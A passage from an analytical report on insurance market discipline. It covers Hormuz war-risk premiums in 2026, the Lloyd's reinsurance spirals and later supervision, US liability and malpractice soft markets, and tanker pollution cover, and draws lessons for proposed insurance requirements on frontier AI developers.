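| 10 July | 2% to 6% | $2m to $6m |

These are market estimates, and actual prices varied with the ship and its route. The Indian Express' *Insurance underwriters say fear brought shipping to a halt, not coverage* gives a lower range of 1% to 1.5% for some ships in March. By July, some owners could also get large discounts if they made no claim.

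Even so, war insurers raised their prices about twelvefold within a week. They could keep adjusting prices because they generally sold seven-day cover and could review it every 24 to 48 hours. An insurer that had sold a one-year AI policy could not respond so quickly if a new test revealed a dangerous capability, unless the policy let it change the terms or cancel.

### Why ships stopped

The insurers' trade bodies in London said that ships stopped because of the danger, not because owners couldn't get cover. They had a motive to say this, since they wanted to avoid blame for an oil shortage, but two facts from other sources support their claim.

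PortNews reports that brokers and underwriters received fewer requests for war cover in July, after an interim ceasefire broke down. A broker at WTW said that insurers still had capacity. This suggests that a shortage of insurance was not keeping ships in port, because in a shortage many owners should have been seeking cover and failing to get it.

Second, the premium was small compared with the value of the oil. Suppose a $250m tanker carries 2 million barrels. A 3% war premium would cost $7.5m, or $3.75 a barrel, at a time when crude sold for less than $100 a barrel. A 10% premium would add $12.50 a barrel. Many buyers would pay this during a shortage, although an owner with a less valuable cargo might not. Attacks raised both the premium and the danger to crews, so it is hard to separate their effects on owners' decisions.

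If a 3% premium covered only the total loss of the ship, insurers would break even if they lost one ship in every 33 voyages. Crews and owners had good reason to avoid a risk anywhere near that high, whatever the insurance paid.

The Hormuz crisis is therefore weak evidence that insurers can halt a dangerous activity. Insurers kept selling cover to owners willing to sail, though some advised shipping companies to pause voyages. A law requiring war insurance would not have stopped these ships. Shipowners also had their own crews and vessels to protect, whereas an AI developer whose model mainly endangered outsiders would have less reason to stop and might pay the higher premium.

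Insurers might have withdrawn if losses had grown much larger. In early March, about 1,000 ships were in the Gulf and nearby waters. Together they were worth more than $25bn, over two and a half times the premiums hull insurers collect worldwide in a year. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that damage to the first seven ships could cost up to $1.75bn, according to The Business Times. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that reinsurers could also reduce the cover they sold to insurers.

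Cheaper insurance alone would not have made the route safe. In March, the United States repeatedly refused shipping companies' requests for naval escorts. Protecting a convoy of five to ten ships would have taken eight to ten destroyers, according to Lloyd's List, a shipping news service. The United States later announced that it had cleared mines from the main shipping lanes. Mondaq's *Strait Of Hormuz* (2026) reports that INTERTANKO, the tanker owners' association, thought this was not enough to restore normal traffic because ships still faced attack. Traffic through the strait was still far below the pre-war level of 130 to 140 ships a day when a projectile set fire to a gas carrier on 31 July. In October, *Hormuz sinking hands marine war underwriters another total loss as attacks surge* (Sellers, 2026) reported that war insurers faced another total loss.

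## Lloyd's of London: the losses of the 1980s and central supervision since

Underwriters at Lloyd's of London priced much of the war cover for the Strait of Hormuz. Lloyd's is a marketplace rather than a single insurer. The sellers are syndicates, which compete for customers and often share large policies. Dyson and Shaikh (2026) count 57 managing agents, the companies that run the syndicates. Each syndicate has its own underwriters and its own capital, which its members supply. Until 1994 all the members were individuals, known as Names, who risked everything they owned on their share of a syndicate's business.

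### One name and one fund

If a syndicate's members can't pay a claim, Lloyd's can pay it from its Central Fund, which the whole membership finances. According to i-law, a legal information service, the fund once paid £100m for syndicates that could not meet their debts, mainly on claims from the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The fund lets every syndicate benefit from the market's reputation. The rating agency AM Best gives Lloyd's as a whole an A+ for financial strength and treats this as the minimum rating for any policy sold there. Customers therefore have little reason to avoid a syndicate with suspiciously low premiums, much as American guaranty funds make customers less wary of weak insurers. Careful syndicates can lose business to a reckless one and later help pay its claims, so they have a reason to want their competitors supervised.

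### How a loss can go round in circles

In the 1980s, the syndicates' losses also spread through the reinsurance they sold one another. Under excess-of-loss reinsurance, an insurer keeps the first part of a loss and the reinsurer pays the rest, up to a limit. Reinsurers can buy the same kind of cover. Buying it from reinsurers elsewhere spreads a loss widely, but many London reinsurers bought theirs from each other.

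Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market* reproduces an example from an inquiry into one group of syndicates. Insurers A and B each keep the first $1m of any loss and buy $9m of cover above that from the other. One of A's customers then claims $3m.

| Payment | A's total payments | B's total payments |
|---|---|---|
| A pays its customer $3m | $3m | $0 |
| B pays A the $2m above A's first $1m | $3m | $2m |
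| A pays B the $1m above B's first $1m | $4m | $2m |
| B pays A $1m, because A's loss has grown | $4m | $3m |
| The same $1m goes back and forth until A has used all its cover | $10m | $9m |
| A pays B $1m and can't recover it | $11m | $9m |

The two insurers have paid out a total of $20m on a $3m loss. After subtracting what they received from each other, A has lost $2m and B $1m. A had expected to lose no more than $1m.

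The gap grows with the size of the claim. If the customer had claimed $10m, A would have lost $9m and B still only $1m, even though A had bought cover for everything above its first $1m. Between them, A and B had planned to keep only $2m of any loss. Buying more cover from each other could only shift the excess between them.

Bain also models 200 insurers that equally share a $1.2bn policy on an oil rig. Each keeps the first $1m of its loss. Outside reinsurers take part of the next $1.5m, and above that the 200 insurers reinsure one another. A $300m loss produces $600m of claims, but a $301m loss produces about $1.3bn, because the last $1m passes through all the remaining cover before anyone has to keep it. If the loss is $550m, the 50 insurers that bought the least reinsurance lose $6m each and the other 150 lose $1m each. The difference does not reflect how well they judged the risk, since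 all 200 took the same share of the same rig.

A $30bn AI policy would need many insurers and a lot of reinsurance, so the same companies could easily end up both insuring and reinsuring it. In the two-insurer example, A and B sold each other $18m of cover but had planned to bear only $2m of losses. A regulator who added up insurers' promises to check that a developer had enough cover could likewise overestimate the losses those insurers were prepared to bear.

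### Why underwriters sold the cover so cheaply

Insurers normally sell excess-of-loss cover in layers, and the higher layers cost less because few losses are big enough to reach them. In a spiral, even a moderate loss can reach the top layers, so they should cost about as much as those below, but London underwriters kept the usual discounts. In litigation after the losses, a judge found that the upper layers were "grossly underrated", and Bain quotes evidence that even specialists did not fully understand the spiral.

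Underwriters who understood the spiral could make money from those who didn't. They could accept a lower layer at a good price, pay less to pass the risk to a higher one, and keep the difference while bearing little or no risk. Skilled underwriters therefore enlarged the spiral. When business was hard to win, others had reason to accept extra risks at low prices if they thought their own reinsurance would cover them. Brokers reportedly also expected an underwriter who wanted reinsurance to accept some of the other syndicates' risks in return.

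Reinsurance between syndicates rose from 9.1% of Lloyd's total premiums in 1984 to 16.1% in 1990. By then an underwriter on a high layer might be several contracts away from the original policy and could not tell which rigs or buildings he was covering, so he could not charge less for safer ones.

### Piper Alpha and the losses that followed

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The direct loss to the London market was about $1bn. Bain cites an official inquiry that put the resulting claims at about ten times the insured loss, or roughly $10bn. Most of this was the same loss claimed repeatedly as it passed between syndicates, but each syndicate had to pay its share before recovering the money from its own reinsurers.

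Lloyd's ended up with about 55% of the Piper Alpha loss, but that figure is weak evidence on its own because Lloyd's specialised in insuring oil platforms. Hurricane Hugo, which struck the Caribbean and the United States in 1989, is a better comparison. A study published in 1986 had estimated that Lloyd's would bear about 15% of the losses from a major American storm, but it bore 36% of Hugo's. Bain attributes this to reinsurers elsewhere using the cheap upper layers to pass their risks to London.

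Lloyd's was also unlucky. CMS Law-Now's *Oil on troubled waters* (2004) lists three more disasters from 1989: the Exxon Valdez oil spill and explosions at a Louisiana pipeline and a petrochemical plant. One actuary calculated that a year worse than 1989 should happen only once in 125 years. Bad luck can explain the number of claims, but not why so many fell on the same few syndicates.

Some syndicates lost about £3.5bn on this kind of reinsurance between 1989 and 1992. Lloyd's as a whole lost about £8bn between 1988 and 1992, and FindLaw's *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal* attributes much of the damage to asbestos and pollution claims. The spiral was therefore one of two large problems, and the asbestos and pollution claims may have been the larger one.

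Many Names had to stop underwriting and sued the agents who had put them into the losing syndicates. Lloyd's eventually offered a settlement in which the Names gave up their legal claims over business from 1992 and earlier. A new company, Equitas, took over the old debts. One judge called the spiral "a multiple game of pass the parcel". In a later case, Equitas had to argue that it could use actuarial models to prove what its reinsurers owed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

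### Central approval and the 2018 review

Since 2003, Lloyd's has examined each syndicate's business plan before the year begins, and it can refuse the plan or limit how much business the syndicate accepts. Unlike the nineteenth-century fire insurers, who relied on agreements that any member could break, Lloyd's can bar a syndicate that defies it from trading in its market.

This power did not prevent another run of bad underwriting. In 2017, after three large hurricanes and several years of falling prices, Lloyd's reported a combined ratio of 114%. The hurricanes caused much of the loss, but syndicates had also kept selling several lines that lost money in ordinary years, and Lloyd's had kept approving their plans.

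In 2018 Lloyd's told every syndicate to identify the worst-performing 10% of its business and either produce a credible plan to fix it or close it. Syndicates cut back or stopped selling marine hull, cargo and yacht cover, among other lines. London's hull underwriters were still describing corrective action in 2020, and the withdrawal from hull insurance was part of it.

The combined ratio fell to about 102% in 2019, rose to 110% in 2020, largely because of the pandemic, and dropped to 84% by 2023. It averaged 88.3% from 2021 to 2025 (AM Best, 2026). The recovery was large, but prices were rising for most of it. Insurance Insider's *Lloyd’s expense ratio falls and rates rise as turnaround takes hold* reported broad price increases and lower expenses in the first half of the year after the review.

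Price increases alone can greatly improve a combined ratio. Suppose an insurer pays £70 in claims and £40 in expenses for every £100 of premium, so its combined ratio is 110%. It then raises prices by 20% and keeps the same customers. If claims stay the same and expenses rise with premiums, claims fall to 58% of premiums and the combined ratio falls to 98%. The insurer now makes an underwriting profit without having refused anyone or asked anyone to be safer. In practice, inflation would raise claims too, so part of the price increase would only keep up with costs.

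AM Best attributes Lloyd's recent results to strong prices and fewer large losses than usual. It attributes those of Syndicate 2001, which the insurer MS Amlin manages, to both "remedial actions and better market conditions". The effects of the two are hard to separate, partly because the review may itself have raised prices. When several syndicates stop insuring hulls, those that remain face less competition. But prices also rose in lines and countries where Lloyd's had little influence.

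The review probably got rid of some bad business sooner than the syndicates would have on their own. It is much weaker evidence that central supervision can maintain discipline in a soft market, because Lloyd's tightened its standards just as prices began to rise, and a badly priced risk is easier to refuse when a better-priced one is available.

### The soft market of 2025 and 2026

Prices at Lloyd's fell 3.7% in 2025, the first decrease in several years, according to City AM's *Lloyd’s profits surge as Tiernan charts course for ‘efficiency’ era*. The market still made a pre-tax profit of £10.6bn, with a combined ratio of 87.6%, up from 86.9% the year before. Dyson and Shaikh found that five groups of managing agents had combined ratios above 100% in 2025, up from one in 2024.

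The next results looked better. Patrick Tiernan, Lloyd's chief executive, reported a combined ratio of 90.8% for the first half of 2026, down from 92.5% a year earlier, although prices had fallen by another 6.7%. Tiernan (2026), in *Chief Executive's statement on the Half Year Results 2026*, also gives enough figures to estimate what the ratio would have been without major losses such as storms and wars:

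| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined ratio | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Major losses | About £2.1bn | £1.4bn |
| Major losses as a share of premiums (estimate) | 10% | 7% |
| Combined ratio without major losses (estimate) | 82% | 84% |

Everyday business had become less profitable, but low disaster losses over six months hid the decline. AM Best (2026) saw the same pattern in the 2025 results. Claims other than large losses had risen relative to premiums, as they tend to in soft markets, while low disaster losses and money released from old reserves kept the total down.

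Syndicates are also selling more cover as it gets cheaper. Premium income rose by 6.9% in the first half of 2026 while prices fell by 6.7%, which implies about 15% more business, ignoring exchange rates. Thirteen new syndicates opened during the year, and *Private equity and the Names are pouring capital back into Lloyd's* (Sellers, 2026) reports that more plan to open in 2027. Lloyd's *Half Year Report 2025* had already attributed falling prices in some lines to insurers reinvesting their profits and chasing sales targets.

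Tiernan says too much capital is competing for familiar risks, "weakening terms and pricing". In response, he will give more freedom to syndicates that have managed past cycles well and supervise weaker ones more closely as conditions worsen. He has also warned syndicates not to expect growth in their main lines in 2027. Managing agents that run syndicates for outside investors forward to Lloyd's only about a fifth of the applications they receive, and Lloyd's turned down £5.1bn of the business that reached it in 2025.

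These are substantial refusals, and an ordinary insurer has no equivalent body to stop it from growing. But they apply only at Lloyd's, so a rejected investor can set up elsewhere and sell the same cover. Tiernan also thinks average prices are still high enough for a combined ratio of 95%. Lloyd's has so far asked syndicates to give up growth, and it doesn't yet know how many would obey if that meant shrinking for several years.

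### What the Prudential Regulation Authority asks for

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises British insurers, including those at Lloyd's. In *Insurance Supervision*, a January 2026 letter to insurers' chief executives about the year's priorities, PRA directors Truran and Khan (2026) warn that the soft market may put pressure on prices, policy terms and the money insurers set aside for claims. They expect boards to maintain "robust underwriting discipline".

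Many large insurers use their own models to work out how much capital they must hold, and the PRA's letter reports that some were assuming better underwriting results than they had achieved in the past. An insurer that assumes it will make a profit can hold less capital, so it is less able to survive if its prices prove too low. The PRA plans to press the insurers with the biggest gaps between assumed and actual profits, and to take further action if they can't justify those gaps.

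Truran and Khan also worry about insurers that let other firms accept risks for them, an arrangement that is growing in London. Armilla sells AI cover this way, backed by two Lloyd's insurers. The PRA wants insurers to monitor such firms closely and plan how they would withdraw from an unprofitable arrangement.

In the same letter, the PRA says it will begin moving all remaining insurers from a formal review every year to one every two years. It argues that this lets supervisors concentrate on the most important risks, and day-to-day supervision continues between reviews. The change also reduces the burden on insurers, which the PRA counts as an advantage because it has a secondary duty to support the industry's growth and competitiveness. In November, Lloyd's announced plans to simplify its structure and cut costs, and said it would preserve its standards of oversight. Neither change has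 to weaken supervision, but both bodies are under pressure to be cheaper and less demanding while the insurers they supervise are under the same pressure.

### Solvent insurers and safer customers

The PRA describes its aim as giving policyholders "financial protection and security". In practice, it checks that insurers can pay, not that a ship is seaworthy or an AI model is safe to release.

An insurer can satisfy a solvency supervisor by raising its prices, lowering its limits, buying more reinsurance or holding more capital. It can also exclude a risk, which leaves someone else with the loss. A supervisor worried about a syndicate's exposure to AI catastrophes might reasonably welcome an exclusion for them, although it would remove both the victims' compensation and the insurer's reason to care about the danger. The insurer could also make its customers safer, but that is usually slower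 and harder to prove.

Adequate prices are not enough either. The flat $300m premium in the worked example covers the expected payout. A supervisor might ask the insurer to add something for expenses and capital but would have no reason to object to the price being flat, so the developer would still skip the safety work.

Supervision could still help indirectly. If the premium does follow the risk, the developer in the example does the safety work only while the price stays above two-thirds of the expected payout. A supervisor that stopped insurers from selling below cost would preserve that incentive, even without examining the model.

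The 2018 review would have been poorly suited to this job, because it looked for business that was already losing money. An insurer that covered the example's release at half the right price would probably go ten years without a claim and count the policy among its best-performing business. The upper layers of the spiral also looked almost free of risk until 1988.

The PRA's questioning of insurers' assumptions is more promising, since a supervisor can do it before losses occur. But one of the PRA's main tests compares the profit an insurer expects with the profit it has made before. Frontier AI lacks the decades of results that hull insurance has, and ten years without large losses would make an optimistic insurer look right even if it had underestimated the risk.

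## American liability insurance: the soft markets before 1985 and 2001

American insurers regularly update their estimates of what past accidents will cost them, so economists can check years later whether the insurers were too optimistic. They have done this for the soft markets in general liability insurance in the early 1980s and medical malpractice insurance in the late 1990s. Both kinds of insurance cover harm to other people, and many claims take years to settle, as claims against AI developers probably would.

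### From cheap cover to a shortage

General liability premiums fell in the early 1980s. High interest rates justified part of the fall, but Harrington and Danzon show that premiums fell faster than insurers' forecasts of claims, even after allowing for interest. Later, more accurate estimates show that insurers' profit margins shrank every year from 1979 to 1984. In 1983 and 1984, premiums no longer covered claims and expenses.

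Liability premiums then rose by 78% in 1985 and 68% in 1986, tripling in two years, according to Cummins and Weiss in *The Structure, Conduct, and Regulation of the Property-Liability Insurance Industry*. Some customers' prices rose by several hundred percent, and many could not get cover at any price. Insurers cut the city of Hartford's cover from $31m to $4m, according to *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis*, a law review article.

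Policies also covered less. GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1986), a report by Congress's investigative agency, describes three changes to the standard policy: a claims-made version, a cap on the insurer's total payments for all claims, and a broader pollution exclusion. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that insurers also planned to deduct the cost of defending a claim from the limit. Nineteen state attorneys general sued in 1988, accusing insurers of conspiring to replace occurrence policies with claims-made ones.

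The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that some businesses closed for lack of cover, while others carried on uninsured and hoped nobody would sue. But GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1988) found that most of the buyers it surveyed stayed insured throughout 1985 and 1986, although insurers cancelled or refused to renew some less common kinds of policy.

### How a revised estimate reveals a low price

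Harrington and Danzon wanted to know whether some insurers had charged too little before the crisis. They had no data on what each insurer charged for the same risk, so they looked at how much each insurer later raised its estimate of claims.

Suppose an insurer charges $80 for policies when it should expect $100 in claims. To hide the underpricing from regulators, it reports that it expects to pay only $75. As claims arrive, it has to raise this estimate to $100, an increase of a third. An insurer that honestly underestimated the risk would also have to raise its estimate. In both cases, the low price should attract customers, so premium income should grow quickly. Bad luck would also raise the estimate, but it would not make premium income grow beforehand.

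They used this to test two explanations for underpricing: that some insurers had little to lose from going bankrupt, and that some suffered from the winner's curse. If the first was right, underpricing should be more common among insurers that relied heavily on reinsurance, which let them sell more cover than regulators would otherwise have allowed for their capital, and less common among mutuals, whose customers own the company and would suffer if it failed. If the second was right, insurers new to the business should have underpriced most. A pattern counted as evidence only if it appeared in both the size of insurers' revisions and the rate of their growth.

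The sample contained about 240 insurers a year from 1980 to 1982. The table shows how much they revised their estimates over the next five years, and how the results varied with reinsurance and ownership.

| | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revision | +19% | +29% | +39% |
| Median revision | +7% | +11% | +20% |
| Revision, per 10 points more reinsurance | +16 points | +6 points* | +27 points |
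| Premium growth, per 10 points more reinsurance | +6 points | +10 points | +6 points |
| Revision, mutuals compared with other insurers | −14 points | −37 points | −26 points |
| Premium growth, mutuals compared with other insurers | −8 points | −13 points | −3 points* |

*Not statistically significant. Reinsurance is the money due from reinsurers as a share of the insurer's assets.

Heavy users of reinsurance grew faster even after subtracting the business they had passed on to reinsurers. The results support the view that some insurers took reckless risks and used reinsurance to conceal them. A cautious insurer with risky customers might also buy a lot of reinsurance and then suffer unexpectedly large losses, but that wouldn't explain the faster growth.

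The evidence against the winner's curse is weaker. New insurers sometimes grew faster but did not have larger upward revisions, though each year's sample included only 16 to 25 of them. Experienced insurers can also disagree about a risk, and this test would not have detected underpricing by the most optimistic of them.

In 1982 even the median insurer had underestimated its claims by a wide margin, so a reckless minority cannot explain most of the losses. Reinsurers revised their claims estimates by about 60 points more than other insurers that year, although they had not grown faster. Harrington and Danzon conclude that most of the industry failed to foresee how claims would rise.

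### Three failures

Harrington's *Public Policy and Property-Liability Insurance* describes three large insurers that failed in the 1980s: Mission, Integrity and Transit Casualty. They had expanded rapidly into risky business such as toxic waste and drug companies' product liability. They let managing general agents choose customers and set prices, much as some insurers do for AI cover today. They also passed risks to hundreds of reinsurers. Some of the reinsurers went bankrupt too, and many others refused to pay, claiming that the three insurers had hidden information from them.

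A congressional report blamed fraud, mismanagement and weak regulation. Harrington thinks this is exaggerated, because the insurers also faced unpredictable increases in claims. Even so, the signals buyers usually rely on were no help. All three insurers had been in business for years, leading accountants audited them, and they kept AM Best's top rating almost until regulators stepped in. A law that accepted AI cover from any top-rated insurer would have accepted all three until then.

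### What guaranty funds do to buyers

Most American states set up guaranty funds after 1969 to protect customers of failed insurers. Around 1990, when Harrington was writing, a typical fund paid up to $300,000 per claim, and usually paid workers' compensation claims in full. After an insurer failed, the fund raised the money by charging the surviving insurers in proportion to their premiums in the state, normally up to 1% or 2% of those premiums a year. By the end of 1989, the failures of Mission, Integrity and Transit Casualty had cost the funds almost $900m.

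This protection gives customers less reason to avoid a cheap, weak insurer. Harrington argues that without the funds, large companies would examine insurers' finances more closely, and brokers would steer customers away from weak insurers to avoid losing those customers later. He thinks the funds probably led to more insurer failures, but that nobody can separate their effect from those of the other causes.

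One remedy is to stop protecting large companies when their insurers fail, since they can afford to investigate insurers themselves. About ten states had adopted limits on this protection based on the customer's wealth. Another remedy is to make customers bear part of the loss, perhaps 10%.

These remedies work badly for liability insurance if the policyholder is judgment-proof, because the victim bears the loss. Harrington argues that when cover is compulsory, people with few assets to protect will want the cheapest policy that satisfies the law, however weak the insurer, and that someone will sell it to them. A wealthy AI developer would have some reason to choose a sound insurer, because it would have to pay victims itself if the insurer failed. A small developer would have much less reason to do so, although its victims would depend most on the insurance.

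A guaranty fund would not cover all the losses from a large disaster. Suppose an AI accident causes $3m of harm to each of 10,000 people, and the insurer that owes them $30bn fails. With a limit of $300,000 per claim, the fund would owe them $3bn, a tenth of their losses, and the cap on what it can charge other insurers each year could delay even that payment.

### Malpractice insurance in the 1990s

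Doctors and hospitals buy malpractice insurance against claims that they harmed a patient. After sharp price rises in the mid-1980s, premiums barely grew for almost 12 years. *“Crises” in Medical Malpractice Insurance* (Harrington, Danzon and Epstein, 2008) describes how this period ended. In December 2001 St Paul, for decades the largest malpractice insurer, announced that it would leave the business. Price increases reached 60% in some states in the two years before 2003, and in 2003 typical prices rose by 17% to 18% after inflation. Doctors in some states went on strike or stopped offering some high-risk services, although there is little evidence that patients across the country lost access to care.

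From 1992 to 1997, malpractice insurers released reserves they had set aside for earlier claims and no longer needed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Actuary Counters Hunter On Med Mal Insurance Crisis* (2002). These releases and strong investment returns kept reported profits up while new business was getting worse. By one estimate, insurers' reserves were about 25% below what they needed by the end of 2001.

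Harrington and colleagues compared each insurer's premium growth with later revisions to its loss ratio, using 445 yearly results from 1994 to 1999 and revisions up to 2002. The table shows how much larger the revision was for each extra 10 points of growth.

| Insurers | 1994–96 | 1997–99 |
|---|---|---|
| With growing premiums | +3.5 points | +12 points |
| With flat or shrinking premiums | −3.4 points* | −1.0 points* |
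| All | −0.8 points* | +2.9 points* |

*Not statistically significant. The +3.5 is only weakly significant.

Among growing insurers late in the soft market, the link between growth and increases in the loss ratio is strong. On average, an insurer that grew by 25% would have had to raise its loss ratio by about 24 points more than one that grew by 5%. This is what one would expect if the faster insurer had grown by charging low prices.

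The finding depends on separating growing insurers from shrinking ones, since there is no significant link across all insurers. The study separates them because an insurer that had underpriced in earlier years might be cutting back while its old mistakes became apparent. St Paul fits this explanation, because it grew more slowly than the market and its estimates still proved too low. But the study doesn't test whether this explanation holds for shrinking insurers in general.

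Insurers that specialised in malpractice grew more slowly and had smaller upward revisions, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Doctors owned or sponsored many of these insurers, which may therefore have known the risks better, had more reason to stay solvent, or both. Being a mutual or using less reinsurance made no clear difference this time, although these traits were the main evidence for reckless underpricing in the 1980s. The later study therefore supports the claim that insurers underpriced but doesn't settle why. Some specialists also priced aggressively. Karls and Forray, writing in the trade press, describe well-capitalised doctor-owned mutuals whose low prices kept competitors away.

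Regulators who watch for fast growth may miss reckless insurers. Of ten malpractice insurers that later failed, only three had grown significantly faster than expected between 1994 and 1999, and five had grown significantly more slowly. An insurer close to failure may already have stopped growing.

### Whether standards loosened as well as prices

Lei and Browne (2017), in *Underwriting Strategy and the Underwriting Cycle in Medical Malpractice Insurance*, ask whether insurers also became less selective. They use three measures:

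- Product concentration is how far an insurer focused on malpractice instead of selling many kinds of insurance.
- Geographic concentration is how far it kept its malpractice business to a few states.
- Focus on safer states is how far it favoured states that cap general damages, which compensate for harm such as pain and suffering.

All three fell in soft markets and rose in hard ones. For example, from 1992 to 2010, malpractice tended to make up a smaller share of malpractice insurers' premiums in years when their combined ratios were high. The correlation was very strong (−0.90), but it rests on only 19 yearly figures.

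Price changes could explain part of this. Suppose an insurer collects $50m from malpractice policies and $50m from others. If malpractice prices rise by 50% and nothing else changes, malpractice grows from 50% to 60% of its premiums, although the insurer covers the same doctors. The other two measures are less affected by price changes, and they moved in the same direction.

The study is therefore good evidence that insurers move into less familiar and riskier markets when competition is strong. An AI equivalent would be a general business insurer that starts covering developers because its usual lines have become unprofitable. The study doesn't measure whether insurers asked doctors fewer questions or inspected fewer hospitals, which would be closer to skipping safety tests on an AI model. Lei and Browne also don't claim to know whether poor results changed insurers' choices or resulted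 from them.

They found that insurers with weakened capital tended to become more selective. This is some evidence against the idea that weak insurers gamble because they have little to lose. Harrington and Danzon had also found no clear sign that insurers with high debts relative to their assets underpriced more. Some weak insurers probably do gamble, but most don't seem to.

### The case against the courts

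Insurers instead blamed the crisis of 1985 on judges and juries, who they said were making more companies liable and awarding larger sums. Cummins and Weiss agree that looser liability rules had made claims more frequent and more expensive over the previous 20 years. Changes in the law are especially dangerous for liability insurers because they can raise the cost of policies already sold.

There is good evidence that claim costs matter. Harrington and colleagues found that growth in reported losses explained 64% of the variation in malpractice premium growth from 1981 to 2003, and that adding interest rates raised this to 76%. *The Effect of Damage Cap Reforms on Medical Malpractice Insurance Market Conditions* also found that states that capped damages recovered faster from malpractice crises.

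But premiums only partly follow claims. Udalova (2022) reports in *How Do Insurers Price Medical Malpractice Insurance?* that a 10% rise in insurers' claim and defence costs led to only about a 4% rise in malpractice premiums, even after allowing up to four years for prices to adjust. Changes in the law also don't easily explain why faster-growing insurers had underestimated their claims by more.

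The two explanations can both be true, because unexpected claims explain why so many insurers lost money at once and price cutting explains why some lost much more than others. The studies can't show how much smaller the crises would have been without the price cutting. AI insurers could face both problems, since courts have decided few cases about AI developers' liability and one important ruling could raise the expected cost of many policies at the same time.

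Malpractice insurance has since had a long soft market without a surge in claims. In *On the Cusp of the Next Medical Malpractice Insurance Crisis*, Peters (2022) pointed out that claims were falling and total payouts were far below their 2002 level, yet insurers' profits had been sinking for a decade. He expected another crisis soon. In 2024, a group of malpractice insurers made its ninth underwriting loss in a row, with a combined ratio of about 106.5% (Medical Liability Monitor, 2025). AM Best reported that underwriting losses had grown again and premium growth had slowed (*Best's Market Segment Report*, May 2026).

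## Pollution cover as a permit to operate: oil tankers and fuel tanks

Some American businesses that lost their liability insurance in 1985 carried on without it. Owners of loaded oil tankers can't legally do that in more than 120 countries, and neither can owners of American petrol stations with underground tanks. Both have to show in advance that someone will pay for a leak. Supporters of an insurance requirement for AI developers want much the same rule, so it matters whether these two rules have prevented leaks or only provided the money to pay for them.

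### The tanker convention

The 1992 Civil Liability Convention, which revised a 1969 treaty, governs liability for oil spills from tankers. IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) reprints the text. The IOPC Funds are international bodies that compensate victims when the shipowner's share runs out.

Liability is strict, so the owner must pay for pollution damage even if nobody was careless. The few exceptions include acts of war, extraordinary natural disasters and deliberate damage by an outsider. The convention also bars most claims against the crew, the pilot, the charterer and the ship's manager, so victims know whom to sue.

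In return, the owner's liability has a limit. For a ship above 5,000 gross tons it is:

limit = 4.51m + 631 × (gross tonnage − 5,000)

The limit is set in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth somewhat more than a dollar. It is SDR 32.9m for a tanker of 50,000 gross tons and reaches its maximum of SDR 89.77m at about 140,000 gross tons. An owner loses the limit only by causing the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen. Gross tonnage measures a ship's size, so a corroded tanker needs no more cover than a new one of the same size.

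If the damage exceeds the owner's limit, an international fund raises the total available to SDR 203m, and a supplementary fund that countries can choose to join raises it to SDR 750m. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea pay for both funds, based on how much oil they receive, not on the condition of the ships that bring it. By 2025 the funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about $1bn.

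The shipowners' limits have not changed since November 2003, when an increase of about 50% took effect three years after governments agreed on it. A law that fixed the amount of AI cover could fall behind the danger much faster.

### How the certificate works

The convention makes insurance a condition of trading in four steps:

1. The owner of a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must have insurance, or another financial guarantee, up to the ship's limit.
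2. A government, normally that of the country where the owner has registered the ship, checks the cover and issues a certificate.
3. The ship carries the certificate, and the issuing government keeps a copy.
4. Each member country must stop uncertified ships under its own flag from trading. It must also make sure that any tanker using its ports or offshore terminals has cover, wherever the ship is registered.

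The last step means that an owner can't escape by registering the ship outside the convention and still use ports inside it.

Other provisions protect victims from disputes between the insurer and the shipowner. An insurer ending the cover early must give the authorities three months' notice, unless the owner surrenders the certificate or gets a new one sooner. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. The insurer can rely on the liability limit, the owner's own defences and the owner's wilful misconduct, but not on a breach of the policy. It must still pay the victims if the owner lied about the ship's condition when buying the cover.

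Like the British rules on employers' liability insurance, the convention mostly puts paying victims ahead of punishing careless policyholders. An insurer therefore has more reason to examine a ship before covering it, since it can't refuse a claim because of what a later investigation finds.

The convention also requires victims to sue within three years of the damage and six years of the incident, which limits how long insurers must wait to learn what a policy has cost. Tanker pollution is therefore a much shorter-tailed risk than the asbestos and malpractice claims that liability insurers misjudged, although the deadlines could leave some victims without compensation.

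### What the shipowners' clubs do

Shipowners buy most of this cover from mutuals called protection and indemnity clubs, or P&I clubs. Like the members of New England's factory mutuals, shipowners can get money back if there is a surplus and may have to pay more if premiums fall short, according to Marsh's *An eye on P&I*. The 12 clubs in the International Group cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going shipping by tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025).

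The clubs compete for members but share large claims. For 2026/27 each club pays the first $10m of a member's claim itself. The clubs share the cost above that up to $100m, where the group's joint reinsurance begins, according to the UK P&I Club. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) describes a further $1bn of reinsurance for claims above $2.35bn.

This arrangement gives each club a reason to care about other clubs' ships, but it gives an individual shipowner much less reason to care about its own. Suppose a member pays 2% of its club's premiums and has a $50m spill. The member's share of the first $10m is $200,000. If its club bears a tenth of the other $40m, the member's share of that is $80,000. The member therefore pays only $280,000, plus any deductible, unless the club raises its premium afterwards.

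A club therefore has to inspect its members' ships or charge careless owners more. According to Steamship Mutual's *Claims Risk Management*, the club surveys the condition of ships above certain ages before they join, as is normal in the International Group. It also reviews how well members' safety and environmental management systems work, so that no single ship puts undue risk on the other members.

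A club can refuse a ship that fails its survey, or expel a member by ending its cover. Twelve clubs that share claims insure 90% of tonnage, so an expelled owner has few established insurers left to try. But the three-month notice period can keep a bad ship certified after the club has decided to drop it.

In *Mutual risk*, Bennett (2001) examined how much the clubs' shared interest in safety affects individual owners' behavior, and concluded that clubs make a "modest contribution" to safety and environmental regulation. That is less than the theory of mutual insurance might suggest, and is consistent with the arithmetic above.

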